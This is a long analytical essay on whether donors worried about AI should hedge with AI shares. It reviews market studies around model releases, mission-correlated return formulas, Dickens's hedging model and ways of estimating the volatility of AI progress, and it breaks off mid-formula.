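Suppose yearly growth in AI is either 10% or 30%, and investors always find out a year ahead which it will be. AI shares return 13% when the news is good and 3% when it is bad.

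| Year | Measured growth this year | Growth investors learn to expect next year | Return on AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 13% |

Returns have zero correlation with the same year's growth, although AI progress determines them completely. Their correlation with the following year's growth is 1. These shares would be an excellent hedge because they pay out a year before the donor needs the money.

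Investors learn about progress at irregular intervals, so shifting the data by a year would not fix the problem. A better test is to look at prices around the dates when news arrived.

### Model releases and bond yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi expected these releases to move even US government bond yields, which have no direct connection to AI, if investors took transformative AI seriously.

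Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The economists then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters brought forward or pushed back their median date for general AI. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases for which forecasters brought the date forward, and yields showed no statistically clear change around the other 13.

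They also ranked the releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 over a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. That is higher than any of Dickens's correlations, but it fell to 0.22 with 30 days on each side, which is too low to distinguish from chance.

A 20-year bond that pays everything at the end gains about 2% when its yield drops by 0.1 percentage points, so long-term bonds would have paid off modestly when AI news was good. But economic theory gives a reason to expect them to lose value on such news. People who expect to be much richer, or who fear they may not be alive, have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up.

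Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for the falls. Investors may expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot, or they may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Some of these effects could reverse if AI suddenly advances a great deal, which is when a donor would most need the hedge.

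The choice of releases also affects the result. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren added open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Yields tended to rise around those releases, and with open and closed models both included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

### Model releases and share prices

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in share prices. The S&P 500 and shares in Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI developers use, mostly moved as they did around randomly chosen dates, whether forecasters had made their predicted dates for general AI earlier or later.

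This is disappointing for anyone planning to hedge with Nvidia shares, but the test could easily have missed a useful response. If Nvidia's yearly volatility is 50%, its volatility over the 61-day window is about 25%. Averaging over 17 releases reduces the standard error to 6%, so the average response would have to be about 12% to be distinguishable from noise. Overlap between the windows weakens the test further.

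Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did find a response by choosing shares differently. Their measure of AI use combines weekly growth in text processed, money spent and active users on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They estimated how strongly each company's shares had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks.

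The most exposed fifth of shares beat the least exposed fifth by an average of 1.7% in the five days around each of 29 releases from leading developers, compared with 0.34% in weeks without such releases. Adjusting for common patterns in share returns, such as differences between large and small companies, reduced the gap around releases to 0.9%, which is only weak evidence of an effect.

The most exposed companies were often not obvious AI companies. Retail had the highest average exposure of ten industries, while high technology's was close to zero. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the chipmaker AMD had one of the most negative. A fund that buys companies with "AI" in their business descriptions may therefore follow AI progress less closely than a basket of stocks chosen by how their prices move.

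These exposures are still a rough guide. Thirteen weeks is a short period for estimating them, and the measure tracks AI use, which can also grow because prices fall or marketing improves. The strategy's average gain of 0.6% a week would compound to about 37% a year, which is too much to expect as a lasting reward. Borri and colleagues note that investors may have been revising their views about which companies AI would help.

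### What a correlation is worth to a donor

Harris turned the correlation into a figure that donors can compare with an ordinary investment return. In *When to diversify?*, he defines the "mission-correlated return" as

correlation × volatility of the asset × volatility of impact per dollar

where impact per dollar is measured relative to its average. This is the covariance part of Roth Tran's expression, stated as a yearly percentage. For AI safety donors, Harris put the benefit of AI shares at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.4% to 3%. He assumed a correlation of 0.3 and thought a donor with fairly low risk aversion might hold 20% of a portfolio in such shares. He also warned against taking the numbers literally, since he had based them partly on Dickens's estimates and not on extensive research of his own.

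If the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, the volatility of AI progress can be used in place of the volatility of impact. The table applies the formula to Dickens's figures, including his assumed asset volatilities of 25% for a basket of shares and 20% for a basket measured relative to the market.

| Measure of progress | Correlation | Volatility of progress | Benefit per year |
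|---|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | 0.21 | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Industry revenue relative to the market | 0.04 | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Averaged benchmark scores | 0.17 | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Model size, from training compute | 0.33 | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| Model size, from parameters | 0.52 | 9.4% | 1.2% |

Four of the five results are close to 1%, even though their correlations range from 0.17 to 0.52. The measures with high correlations have low volatilities, so the product of the two varies less than either one does.

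Each row takes its correlation and volatility from the same measure so that random error in the measure cancels out. Suppose half the variance in benchmark growth is random error. The true volatility is then 10.9% instead of 15.4%, and the true correlation is 0.24 instead of 0.17, but their product is the same. Combining the 0.52 correlation from parameters with the 15.4% volatility from benchmarks would give a benefit of 2% a year, which neither measure supports.

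### Contracts designed to follow AI

A donor could try to buy an investment that follows AI progress more closely. Dickens considered asking an investment bank for an "AI progress swap", a contract that would gain value when progress accelerated and lose value when it slowed. He rejected the idea because new financial products tend to be expensive, and he found that a higher correlation with AI progress could not make up for even a modest negative return.

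Under Harris's formula, if AI progress has a volatility of 15%, a swap with 25% volatility and a 0.9 correlation with that progress is worth 3.4% a year to the donor as a hedge. An ordinary basket of AI shares with the same volatility but a correlation of 0.2 is worth 0.75%. If the swap ties up as much money as the shares would, it is the better purchase only if its expected return is less than 2.6 points below theirs. With shares expected to return 7%, the swap would have to return more than 4.4%, but a bank would probably charge enough to make its return negative.

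The contract would also need to define progress. If it paid according to a benchmark score, the payout could depend on how a dispute over test software was resolved. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, would have led to very different payouts.

Exchanges have started to design contracts on the price of computing power. In August, CME Group (2026), a large derivatives exchange, and the data company Silicon Data announced plans for two futures contracts on the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. They set a launch date of 5 October, subject to regulatory review. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn, which runs a market for computing power, plan rival contracts.

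According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 hours of rental, about one month, and settles in cash. If that month's rental price is 50 cents an hour above the agreed futures price, the buyer gains $365. Contracts are available for up to 36 months ahead.

These contracts suit companies that rent chips better than they suit donors. Rapid progress might raise rents because more people want to run AI models. It might also lower them, if new chips make the H100 obsolete or better software lets models run on less hardware. The contracts have no price history that could show which effect is stronger.

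### Paying for a hedge that others want

Harris's 1% is worth having only if AI shares earn at least as much as other investments with the same risk. They might earn less if many ordinary investors also buy them as protection against AI.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this effect. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, states that AI generated the paper. He supplied the outline, wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and corrected a few errors by hand.

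In the model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity, has a small chance of happening each year. Total consumption then rises by half, but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Households would like to own the private companies that gain most, but they can't, so they buy listed AI shares instead. In a singularity, the dividends on these shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth.

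The household values an asset today at the average of

0.96 × (consumption growth)^−4 × (next year's price + dividend)

where 0.96 reflects impatience and 4 is relative risk aversion. When consumption falls to 0.75 of its former level, the middle term is about 3.2, so a dollar received then counts more than three times as much as one received if consumption had not changed. AI shares therefore command a higher price.

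| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it causes extinction | AI share price, as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk reduces the premium, because a payout is worthless if nobody is alive to spend it. The same applies to a donor's hedge.

The high price of AI shares lowers the buyer's expected return. With a 1% yearly chance of singularity and no extinction risk, Chen's parameters imply that AI shares return about 3.8 percentage points less than other shares in every ordinary year. In the year of a singularity, they return roughly 150%, against about 30% for other shares. Averaged over both cases, AI shares return about 2.6 points a year less, more than twice Harris's central estimate of the benefit.

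But these numbers are assumed, and high prices might simply mean that investors expect AI profits to grow. Chen also acknowledges errors in the preface, including an incorrect proposition about when households would block AI development. The prices in the table don't depend on that proposition.

Exposed shares earned more than others in the data from Borri and colleagues, which seems to contradict Chen's result. Both results could hold if investors became more worried about AI during those years. In the model, a rise in the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1% lifts the price of AI shares by 71%. Investors who already owned the shares would make that gain, while those who bought afterwards would earn less.

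### Whether AI shares would fall when donors most need money

Hedging against fast AI progress is different from hedging against bad outcomes. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), raises the worry that AI shares would collapse in worlds where AGI goes badly. Donations probably matter most in those worlds, but donors who hold AI shares would have much less to give than if AGI had gone well.

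The post also includes the reply that, if AI shares fall sharply, the most likely reason may be that AI turned out less capable than investors had hoped. Safety work would then be less urgent, and donors could better afford the loss. The questioner was unconvinced and thought the technical evidence pointed to continued progress.

Each could be right in a different world, so the answer depends on how likely each world is and how much a dollar is worth there. Three such worlds are described below.

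| World | Chance | Return on AI shares | Value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | −20% | 1 |
| Fast progress, no crisis | 40% | +100% | 2 |
| Fast progress with a crisis | 10% | −50% | x |

The covariance between the return and the value of a dollar is 0.375 − 0.075x, where x is the value of a dollar in the crisis relative to its value in the slow world. If x is below 5, the covariance is positive and AI shares work as a hedge, even though they fail in the crisis. If x is above 5, the covariance is negative and the donor should hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor. If the crisis leaves no time to spend money usefully, x could be close to zero, which strengthens the case for the hedge.

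Other donors' investments also affect x. If many of them hold AI shares, a crash leaves the whole field short of money, and each remaining dollar is worth more. Harris thought avoiding the assets other donors already hold mattered more for most effective altruists than hedging a particular cause. A donor with AI shares could also sell some as they rise, before any crisis, but would give up part of the hedge without knowing how much further AI would progress.

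## How the volatility estimate changes the decision to hedge

Roth Tran's result does not determine how large a hedge should be, so Dickens built a model to quantify the choice. He concluded that donors worried about AI should probably not hedge with their next dollar.

The volatility of AI progress changes the decision to hedge only if the donor's alternative is an ordinary mix of the world's shares and bonds. In that case, doubling the volatility halves the correlation required for a hedge to be worthwhile. If the donor has access to a much better portfolio, hedging is the worse choice at every volatility in Dickens's main range.

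### The choice in Dickens's model

Dickens imagined a donor with half their money in a legacy asset, an investment they would not choose today but still own for historical reasons. A company founder's shares are a typical example. The other half is in the mean-variance optimal portfolio. The donor sells a little of the legacy asset and can use the money to buy either more of the optimal portfolio or a hedge asset, such as a basket of AI shares.

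The model asks how best to use the next dollar rather than what the ideal portfolio is. Dickens thought the first question mattered more because many donors can't sell their holdings quickly. He expected effective altruists to need at least ten years to reach their ideal portfolio.

To compare investments at the same risk, he used borrowed money to raise the volatility of both to 30%. The return on a levered investment is then

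i + 30% × (r − i)/v

where i is the interest rate on the loan, r is the investment's ordinary expected return and v is its ordinary volatility. Dickens set the interest rate at 2%.

| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Expected return at 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 7% |

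The global market portfolio is a mix of the world's shares and bonds. A factor portfolio holds more of the investments whose features have gone with higher returns in the past, such as a low price relative to the company's assets or a recent rise in price. Dickens believed in factor investing but did not expect to convince everyone, so he reported results for both. The formula gives 18% for the factor portfolio, compared with his 19%, probably because he rounded the inputs.

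Dickens assumed that investors price AI shares correctly, and so gave them the same expected return as the US stock market. They end up 4 points behind the global market portfolio because they earn less per unit of risk.

None of these investments is safe at 30% volatility. Dickens calculated that a well-diversified portfolio with that much risk would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in the 2008 recession.

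### Scoring the next dollar

In Dickens's main version, the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. If AI progress grows by a fraction g, each dollar does g more good. The value of a dollar also falls as the donor gets richer. If current holdings return p and relative risk aversion is γ, it falls by about γ × p. A dollar invested at a return of r therefore does an amount of good proportional to

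(1 + r) × (1 + g − γp)

The donor wants the investment for which this is highest on average. Multiplying it out gives some terms without r, which are the same for every investment and can't affect the choice. Over a short period, the product of two average growth rates is small enough to ignore. That leaves

score = average r − γ × Cov(r, p) + Cov(r, g)

The first term is the expected return, the second is a penalty for moving together with what the donor already owns, and the third is the benefit of the hedge, which is Harris's mission-correlated return. The score is exact if all the quantities follow the log-normal distributions that Dickens assumed and the donor rebalances continuously.

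With a correlation of 0.2, AI progress volatility of 15% and asset volatility of 30%, the hedge benefit is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.30, or 0.9 percentage points a year. The levered AI shares are then as attractive as an otherwise identical investment that returns 8.9%.

The penalty depends on the correlations of AI shares with the global market portfolio (0.6) and with the legacy asset (0.7), which Dickens estimated from US industry returns. The donor's current holdings are split equally between that portfolio and the legacy asset. If every holding has a volatility of 30%, and so a variance of 0.09, the covariance of AI shares with the donor's current holdings is the average of 0.6 × 0.09 and 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.0585. The same calculation gives 0.072 for the global market portfolio, which has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the legacy asset.

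The table shows the scores, in percentage points a year, for a risk aversion of 2. Dickens assumed that AI progress has no correlation with the global market portfolio and a correlation of 0.2 with the legacy asset.

| Investment | Expected return | Risk penalty | Hedge benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 12.0 | 14.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| AI shares | 8.0 | 11.7 | 0.9 | −2.8 |
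| Legacy asset | 7.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 | −6.5 |

The global market portfolio scores only 0.4 points higher than the alternative. Selling the legacy asset improves the score by about 4 points whichever of the two the donor buys, so selling the concentrated holding matters about ten times as much as the choice of replacement.

### At what volatility the decision flips

AI shares start 1.3 points behind before the hedge benefit. To catch up, they need

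0.30 × correlation × volatility of AI progress > 0.013

so the correlation multiplied by the volatility must be above about 0.043. The table compares this rule with the thresholds Dickens published. Those came from his own computer model, while the last three columns are calculated from his inputs with the score above.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, according to Dickens | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 1.1 |
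|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 5% | No plausible value | 0.87 | Impossible | Impossible |

Dickens's list of inputs gives risk aversion as 1.5, but his appendix gives it as 2 and explains that he chose this value to be generous to hedging. His earlier essay doesn't settle which he used, because it tested 1.1, 1.5 and 2. He must have used 2, because only that value produces thresholds close to his.

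The rule fails to reproduce one of Dickens's results. He reported that a hedge needs a correlation of at least 0.4 at the 51% volatility he derived from model size, but the rule gives 0.09. His figure also conflicts with his other thresholds, because a hedge that is worthwhile with a correlation of 0.25 at 20% volatility should need a lower correlation at 51%. He may have made a mistake or changed another input for that test.

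Applying the rule to measured data requires a correlation and a volatility from the same measure of AI progress. Dickens's data provide five such pairs, and only the one based on the number of parameters passes, with 0.52 × 9.4%, or 0.049, compared with 0.026 for averaged benchmark scores. Even that result is doubtful, because the S&P 500 had a correlation of 0.50 with the same measure. If the donor's diversified portfolio also rises with AI progress, it is also a hedge, and only the difference between the two correlations counts.

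For example, if the global market portfolio had a correlation of 0.15 with AI progress, the correlation AI shares would need at 15% volatility would rise from 0.29 to 0.44. Dickens's estimate of zero correlation for the market portfolio is fragile, because such correlations depend heavily on the starting year.

### Risk aversion and borrowing

A risk aversion of 2 is hard to reconcile with a target of 30% volatility. Every investment in the score table does worse than cash, which earns 2% without adding risk. A donor with that risk aversion should hold less of every risky investment and borrow less.

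Someone who invests only in the global market portfolio should choose a volatility equal to the market's return above the interest rate, divided by the market's volatility and by the investor's risk aversion (γ). With a 5% return, 9% volatility and 2% interest, that is 0.33/γ, so a risk aversion of 2 gives 17%. A donor who wants 30% must have a risk aversion of about 1.1, and AI shares would then need a correlation of 0.42 even at 20% volatility. With the factor portfolio, a risk aversion of 2 gives 27%, which nearly removes the conflict with wanting 30%.

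A less risk-averse donor has more reason to choose the global market portfolio, because the 4-point gap in expected return matters more to them. They also care less about the main advantage of AI shares in this comparison, which is that the shares overlap less with what the donor already owns.

The threshold for hedging also depends on whether the donor already borrows to invest. Dickens wrote that almost no effective altruist uses leverage, but his thresholds fit the score only if the donor has already levered the half invested in the global market portfolio. If that half still has its ordinary volatility of 9%, buying more of the portfolio adds much less risk relative to the alternative. The correlation multiplied by the volatility must then be above 0.127 instead of 0.043. AI shares need a correlation of 0.64 if the volatility of AI progress is 20%, and 0.85 if it is 15%.

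This fits Dickens's explanation of why hedging usually lost. He argued that most donors use too little leverage, so adding some to a diversified portfolio would help them a lot, and hedging is the better choice only if it would help even more.

A higher interest rate could reverse the result. Dickens chose 2% because a large broker charged 1.83% in May 2022 on loans above $100,000. To reach 30% volatility, a donor must borrow $2.33 for every dollar of their own in the global market portfolio, but only 20 cents for AI shares. If the interest rate rises by one point and expected returns before interest stay the same, the return after interest falls by 2.3 points for the global market portfolio and 0.2 for AI shares. AI shares would then be ahead by 1.7 points in the example.

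Expected returns would probably rise too. If they all rose by as much as the interest rate, the 4-point gap would stay the same. The donor therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of how much a diversified portfolio earns above the cost of borrowing, and a one-point error in that estimate matters more than whether volatility is 5% or 20%.

### When the alternative is better or worse

Dickens found that hedging looked unfavourable against a factor portfolio even with optimistic values for volatility and correlation. The score gives the same result, because a factor portfolio that returns 19% is about 8 points ahead before any hedge benefit. AI shares could not make up that difference at 20% volatility, even with a perfect correlation.

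The hedge can return less than the alternatives even in a year of unusually fast AI progress. Suppose progress is one standard deviation faster than usual, and AI shares have a correlation of 0.2 with it. The levered AI shares then return 14% on average, while the global market portfolio returns the same 12% as usual. The factor portfolio returns 16%, even though its slightly negative correlation with AI progress lowers its return by 3 points. Returns are so noisy that the levered AI shares, despite their 2-point higher average, are only slightly more likely than not to beat the global market portfolio.

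Dickens contrasted this with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and buys nothing but wheat. If wheat becomes 5% more expensive, the bakery loses almost half its profit, so a hedge against wheat prices is very valuable. In Dickens's model, if AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a donor's money becomes only about 5% more valuable. The bakery can also buy contracts that follow the price of wheat almost exactly.

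For a donor who cannot borrow, the global market portfolio returns only 5%, while AI shares return 7%. Dickens thought donors with strict limits on leverage should probably hedge, because they need high returns and can't get them by borrowing. With his inputs, 15% volatility and a correlation of 0.2, he is right if their risk aversion is below about 1.3. At a risk aversion of 2, AI shares are 1.4 points worse than the market portfolio, because their extra return does not make up for their extra risk.

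His earlier essay reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With no borrowing, a risk aversion of 2 and AI progress volatility of 20%, it recommended no hedge at a correlation of 0.25, 2% of the portfolio at 0.5, and 13% at 0.9. The hedge was a market-neutral position, in which the donor buys AI shares and bets against the rest of the market. Dickens assumed an expected return of zero for this position, so every dollar put into it, unlike a dollar put into ordinary AI shares, gave up the 8% he expected from the ordinary portfolio.

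The case for AI shares also becomes much stronger if they beat the market. Dickens calculated that, with 10% volatility and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares are better than the global market portfolio if they beat the market by only about 1 percentage point a year. To be better than the factor portfolio, they need a margin of 10 points under those assumptions and 3 points under favourable ones. With the volatility estimated from the score, the required margin is about 6 points in the less favourable case, which is still a lot to expect every year.

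A small error in the expected return can therefore easily change the decision whether to hedge, and nobody can estimate the future return of AI shares to within a percentage point.

### How the value of money depends on AI

The assumption that a dollar's value rises in proportion to AI progress came from the urn argument, in which halving the time until powerful AI makes a donor's contribution about twice as likely to be decisive. Dickens noted that this is only approximate, because when the urn holds a limited number of ideas, doubling the number of draws less than doubles the chance of finding a particular one.

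In his earlier essay, he allowed for other relationships by making a dollar's value proportional to AI progress raised to the power *a*, which makes the hedge benefit *a* times as large. The table uses AI progress volatility of 15% and a risk aversion of 2, and assumes a correlation of 0.2 for the hedge benefit.

| Power a | Value of a dollar when AI progress doubles | Hedge benefit per year | Correlation AI shares need |
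|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadruples | 1.8 points | 0.14 |
| 1 | Doubles | 0.9 points | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 0.45 points | 0.58 |
| 0 | Stays the same | None | No correlation is enough |
| −1 | Halves | −0.9 points | Below −0.29 |

In the last row, the donor wants more money when AI progress is slow, so a positive correlation is a reason to avoid AI shares and perhaps even to bet against them.

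The power and the volatility affect the decision only through their product, so a donor can't choose them separately. The longest time horizon in METR's data has grown about 17-fold a year since 2024, and its log growth had a volatility of about 150%. Putting 150% into the rule would make almost any positive correlation look sufficient. But with a power of 1, a dollar for alignment research would also become 17 times as valuable every year. A donor who finds this absurd should use a much lower power with time horizons than with benchmark errors. The decision requires the volatility of the value of a dollar for alignment research, which no benchmark measures.

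Dickens tried two other ways of describing that value. In one, powerful AI goes well if researchers have done enough alignment work before it arrives, and badly otherwise. An extra dollar then matters only if the work would otherwise fall just short of enough.

Suppose the amount of research required follows a bell curve centered on 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. Researchers will complete 140 units in time if AI progresses slowly, 100 if it progresses at medium speed, and 60 if it progresses quickly.

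| Speed of AI | Research done in time | Chance of success | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 140 | 98% | +0.3 points |
| Medium | 100 | 50% | +2.0 points |
| Fast | 60 | 2% | +0.3 points |

A donor who expects slow progress should hedge against medium-speed progress, which would make money about seven times as valuable, but a donor who expects medium speed should not hedge, because money loses value if AI is either faster or slower. The direction of the hedge therefore depends on how close the field is to having enough research. Dickens set this version aside because it depends heavily on the two forecasts, and because people usually think extra research is more valuable when less has been done.

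The other version assumes that the donor's wealth compounds until powerful AI arrives. Each dollar spent at that point has some chance of solving the alignment problem, and each further dollar adds a smaller chance. If AI arrives sooner, the donor has had less time to build wealth, which still makes each dollar more valuable. But a lower return does more damage in this version because it compounds for the whole period.

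The Metaculus forecast that Dickens used had a typical wait of 22 years. Over that time, an annual return of 12% multiplies wealth by 12.1, and a return of 8% multiplies it by 5.4. An investor in AI shares would therefore end with less than half as much money. Dickens found that the shares made up for this shortfall only under highly implausible conditions, such as a hedge asset with a volatility of 300%.

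Forecast waiting times have since become much shorter, which reduces the cost of a lower return. Over two years, the same returns multiply wealth by 1.25 and 1.17. But Dickens tested a much wider range of waiting times and still found no reasonable case for hedging, so a shorter wait probably doesn't reverse his result.

He thought this version might be more accurate than his main one, and that there was a 75% chance the main one overstated the value of hedging. Uncertainty about how AI affects the value of money matters more than uncertainty about volatility, because it can change the direction in which the donor should invest.

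### Volatility compared with the other inputs

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from a baseline of 15% volatility, a correlation of 0.2 and a risk aversion of 2. The figures are calculated from the score and are not Dickens's own. A positive number means the diversified portfolio is better than AI shares.

| Change | Lead of the diversified portfolio, in points per year |
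|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Volatility of AI progress is 5% | 1.0 |
| Volatility of AI progress is 20% | 0.1 |
| AI shares' correlation with AI progress is 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Risk aversion is 1.1 | 1.6 |
| AI shares have a correlation of 0.9 with the legacy asset | 2.2 |
| The donor's existing diversified half has no leverage | 2.9 |
| The diversified portfolio is a factor portfolio | 7.0 |
| AI shares beat the market by 1 point | −0.8 |
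| The value of a dollar falls in proportion to AI progress | 2.2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, raising volatility from 5% to 20% changes the result by 0.9 points, which isn't enough to change the decision. At 0.3, the same increase in volatility turns a 0.9-point lead for the diversified portfolio into a 0.5-point lead for AI shares. Volatility therefore matters most to a donor who has already found a fairly good hedge.

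Many effective altruists already own technology shares, often through one large donor's company. If the correlation between AI shares and these legacy holdings is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the risk penalty rises by 1.8 points, which is twice the hedge benefit.

Harris reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He considered a risky company that makes up 30% of the wealth effective altruists plan to give. When the company does well, other donors are rich and extra money achieves less. He estimated that this covariance costs a donor about 10% a year, which is ten times his central estimate of the benefit of AI shares to AI safety donors.

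Dickens thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar. Because AI shares might beat the market, he was less confident, at 60%, that donors had no good reason of any kind to own extra ones. He also gave a 20% chance that he had missed a crucial consideration.

### The next dollar and the long run

Dickens's results for the long run seem to contradict this. He found that donors who could rearrange all their money at once should put between 5% and 24% of it into the hedge asset. He varied the volatility of AI progress from 5% to 20%, the correlation from 0.25 to 0.6 and risk aversion from 1.1 to 2.

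The same portfolios contained between 296% and 538% of the donor's wealth in the mean-variance optimal portfolio, because Dickens allowed unlimited borrowing at no interest. A donor with only 50% of their wealth in the optimal portfolio is much further from that target than from the target for the hedge. The next dollar should therefore go into the optimal portfolio, although the ideal mix includes some of both. When Dickens limited total investments to twice the donor's wealth, the best choice was 200% in the optimal portfolio and nothing in the hedge, even with the inputs most favourable to hedging.

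The score explains how the long-run holding depends on volatility. Take a market-neutral hedge that earns nothing above the interest rate and has no correlation with the donor's other investments. Its only benefit is the covariance with AI progress, and its risk penalty grows with the amount held. The two are equal when the share of wealth in the hedge is

correlation × volatility of AI progress / (γ × volatility of the hedge)

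If the correlation is 0.2, AI progress volatility is 15%, risk aversion is 2 and hedge volatility is 20%, the donor should hold 7.5% in the hedge. Across Dickens's full set of inputs, this formula gives a range of about 3% to 55%, which is wider than the range he published. His essay does not show how he combined the inputs, and he warned readers not to treat his range as realistic limits.

The gain from such a hedge is small. The first dollar earns the full covariance benefit, 0.6 percentage points a year in this example, but the risk penalty steadily reduces the gain on each further dollar until the last adds nothing. The average gain is therefore 0.3 points on the 7.5% of the portfolio in the hedge, or about 0.02 points on the whole portfolio. For a donor with $10 million, that is roughly $2,250 a year before trading costs.

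This gain grows with the square of volatility, because higher volatility increases both the best amount to hold and the benefit of each dollar held. With 20% volatility and a correlation of 0.5, the donor should hold 25%, and the gain is 0.25 points, or $25,000 a year on $10 million. A better volatility estimate is therefore worth much more to a donor who could achieve a correlation of 0.5 than to one limited to 0.2. In his earlier essay, Dickens found that adding the best amount of hedging raised expected utility by 0.01% to 0.3%.

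### Whether buying AI shares speeds up AI

A donor who fears fast AI progress might speed it up by investing in the companies that produce it. Dickens left this effect out of his model. He warned that the harm could outweigh the benefit of hedging, and he advised donors inclined to hedge to study the question first.

Buying existing shares on an exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. But extra demand can push up the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money or pay its staff in shares. Dickens found mixed evidence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that selling shares in a harmful company works somewhat well. Harris had calculated, in unpublished work, that the effect was real but negligible.

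According to *When to diversify?*, each extra dollar invested in an average US listed company increases the company's size by about 3 cents, and the effect is smaller for the largest companies. A donor who buys $1 million of AI shares would therefore make the companies about $30,000 larger. At Harris's estimate of 1% a year, the hedge is worth $10,000 a year to the same donor.

The hedge is not worthwhile if a dollar of extra company size does at least a third as much harm in a year as a donated dollar does good. Nobody has measured that ratio. A donor who thinks safety research is very short of money compared with AI companies would probably expect it to be well below a third, because an extra dollar makes less difference to a company that already has billions.

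*When to diversify?* recommends hedging with shares of large, heavily traded companies, where one investor has little influence. The 3-cent estimate does not apply to a donor who buys new shares from an AI developer, because the developer receives the whole amount. A donor who wants to hedge without financing AI development should avoid buying those shares, even if they follow AI progress more closely than shares of a large technology company.

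## When to widen the estimate for planning

A planner often has good reason to assume more volatility than past data show. The record covers few years, extreme years may be more common than they were in that period, the trend can change, and nobody knows what average growth will be. All of this uncertainty matters for a plan that has to survive very fast progress, but a donor deciding whether to hedge needs to consider only the part that is correlated with the asset's returns.

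### Unknown average growth

If yearly volatility is 15% and yearly surprises are independent, the surprises have a combined standard deviation of 15% × √5, or 34%, after five years. Suppose the planner's estimate of average yearly growth is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An error in that average repeats every year instead of partly canceling out as the surprises do, so after five years it alone has a standard deviation of 5 × 15, or 75 percentage points.

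If the two are independent, their squares add up. The total is √(34² + 75²), or 82% over five years, and dividing by √5 gives 37% a year. In general,

equivalent yearly volatility = √(v² + h × u²)

where v is the yearly volatility, u is the uncertainty about average growth and h is the number of years.

| Years ahead | Yearly surprises | Error in the average | Together | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
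| 1 | 15% | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 21% | 30% | 37% | 26% |
| 5 | 34% | 75% | 82% | 37% |
| 10 | 47% | 150% | 157% | 50% |

A widened figure therefore means little unless the planner also gives the number of years.

Widening the estimate affects the chance of extreme outcomes most. If log growth averages 40% a year, the median outcome after five years is a 7.4-fold improvement. Increasing the standard deviation from 34% to 82% raises the chance of at least a tenfold improvement from 18% to 36%, and the chance of at least a twentyfold improvement from about 0.1% to 11%.

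Sampling error explains only part of an uncertainty of 15 points. The standard error of average growth is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. That gives 2.6 points for Dickens's full 35 years of benchmark data, 5 points for the last ten years and 7 points for the last five. The rest is doubt about whether future growth will resemble past growth.

Recent revisions suggest that such doubt is reasonable. Over about three months, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which raises the implied yearly log growth by 38%. An error of the same proportion in Dickens's 2015–2019 average of 41% a year would be about 15 percentage points. Part of the revision came from METR's new set of tasks, so it reflects a change in the measure as well as faster progress.

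Investors have the same problem with shares, even though they have far more data. Pástor and Stambaugh (2009) found that shares are riskier over long periods than short ones, even with two centuries of data. Good and bad years tend to even out, which reduces the risk, but other uncertainties, especially about the average return, more than offset this effect.

A planner can narrow the range by ruling out implausible averages. With a central estimate of 20% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a bell curve gives a 9% chance that average growth is negative. The frontier can never fall, so a planner who measures progress by the frontier can discard the negative part of the curve.

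### Few years and possible fat tails

A short record makes both the average and the volatility uncertain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that accounts for both. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average plus a random shock. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

v² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

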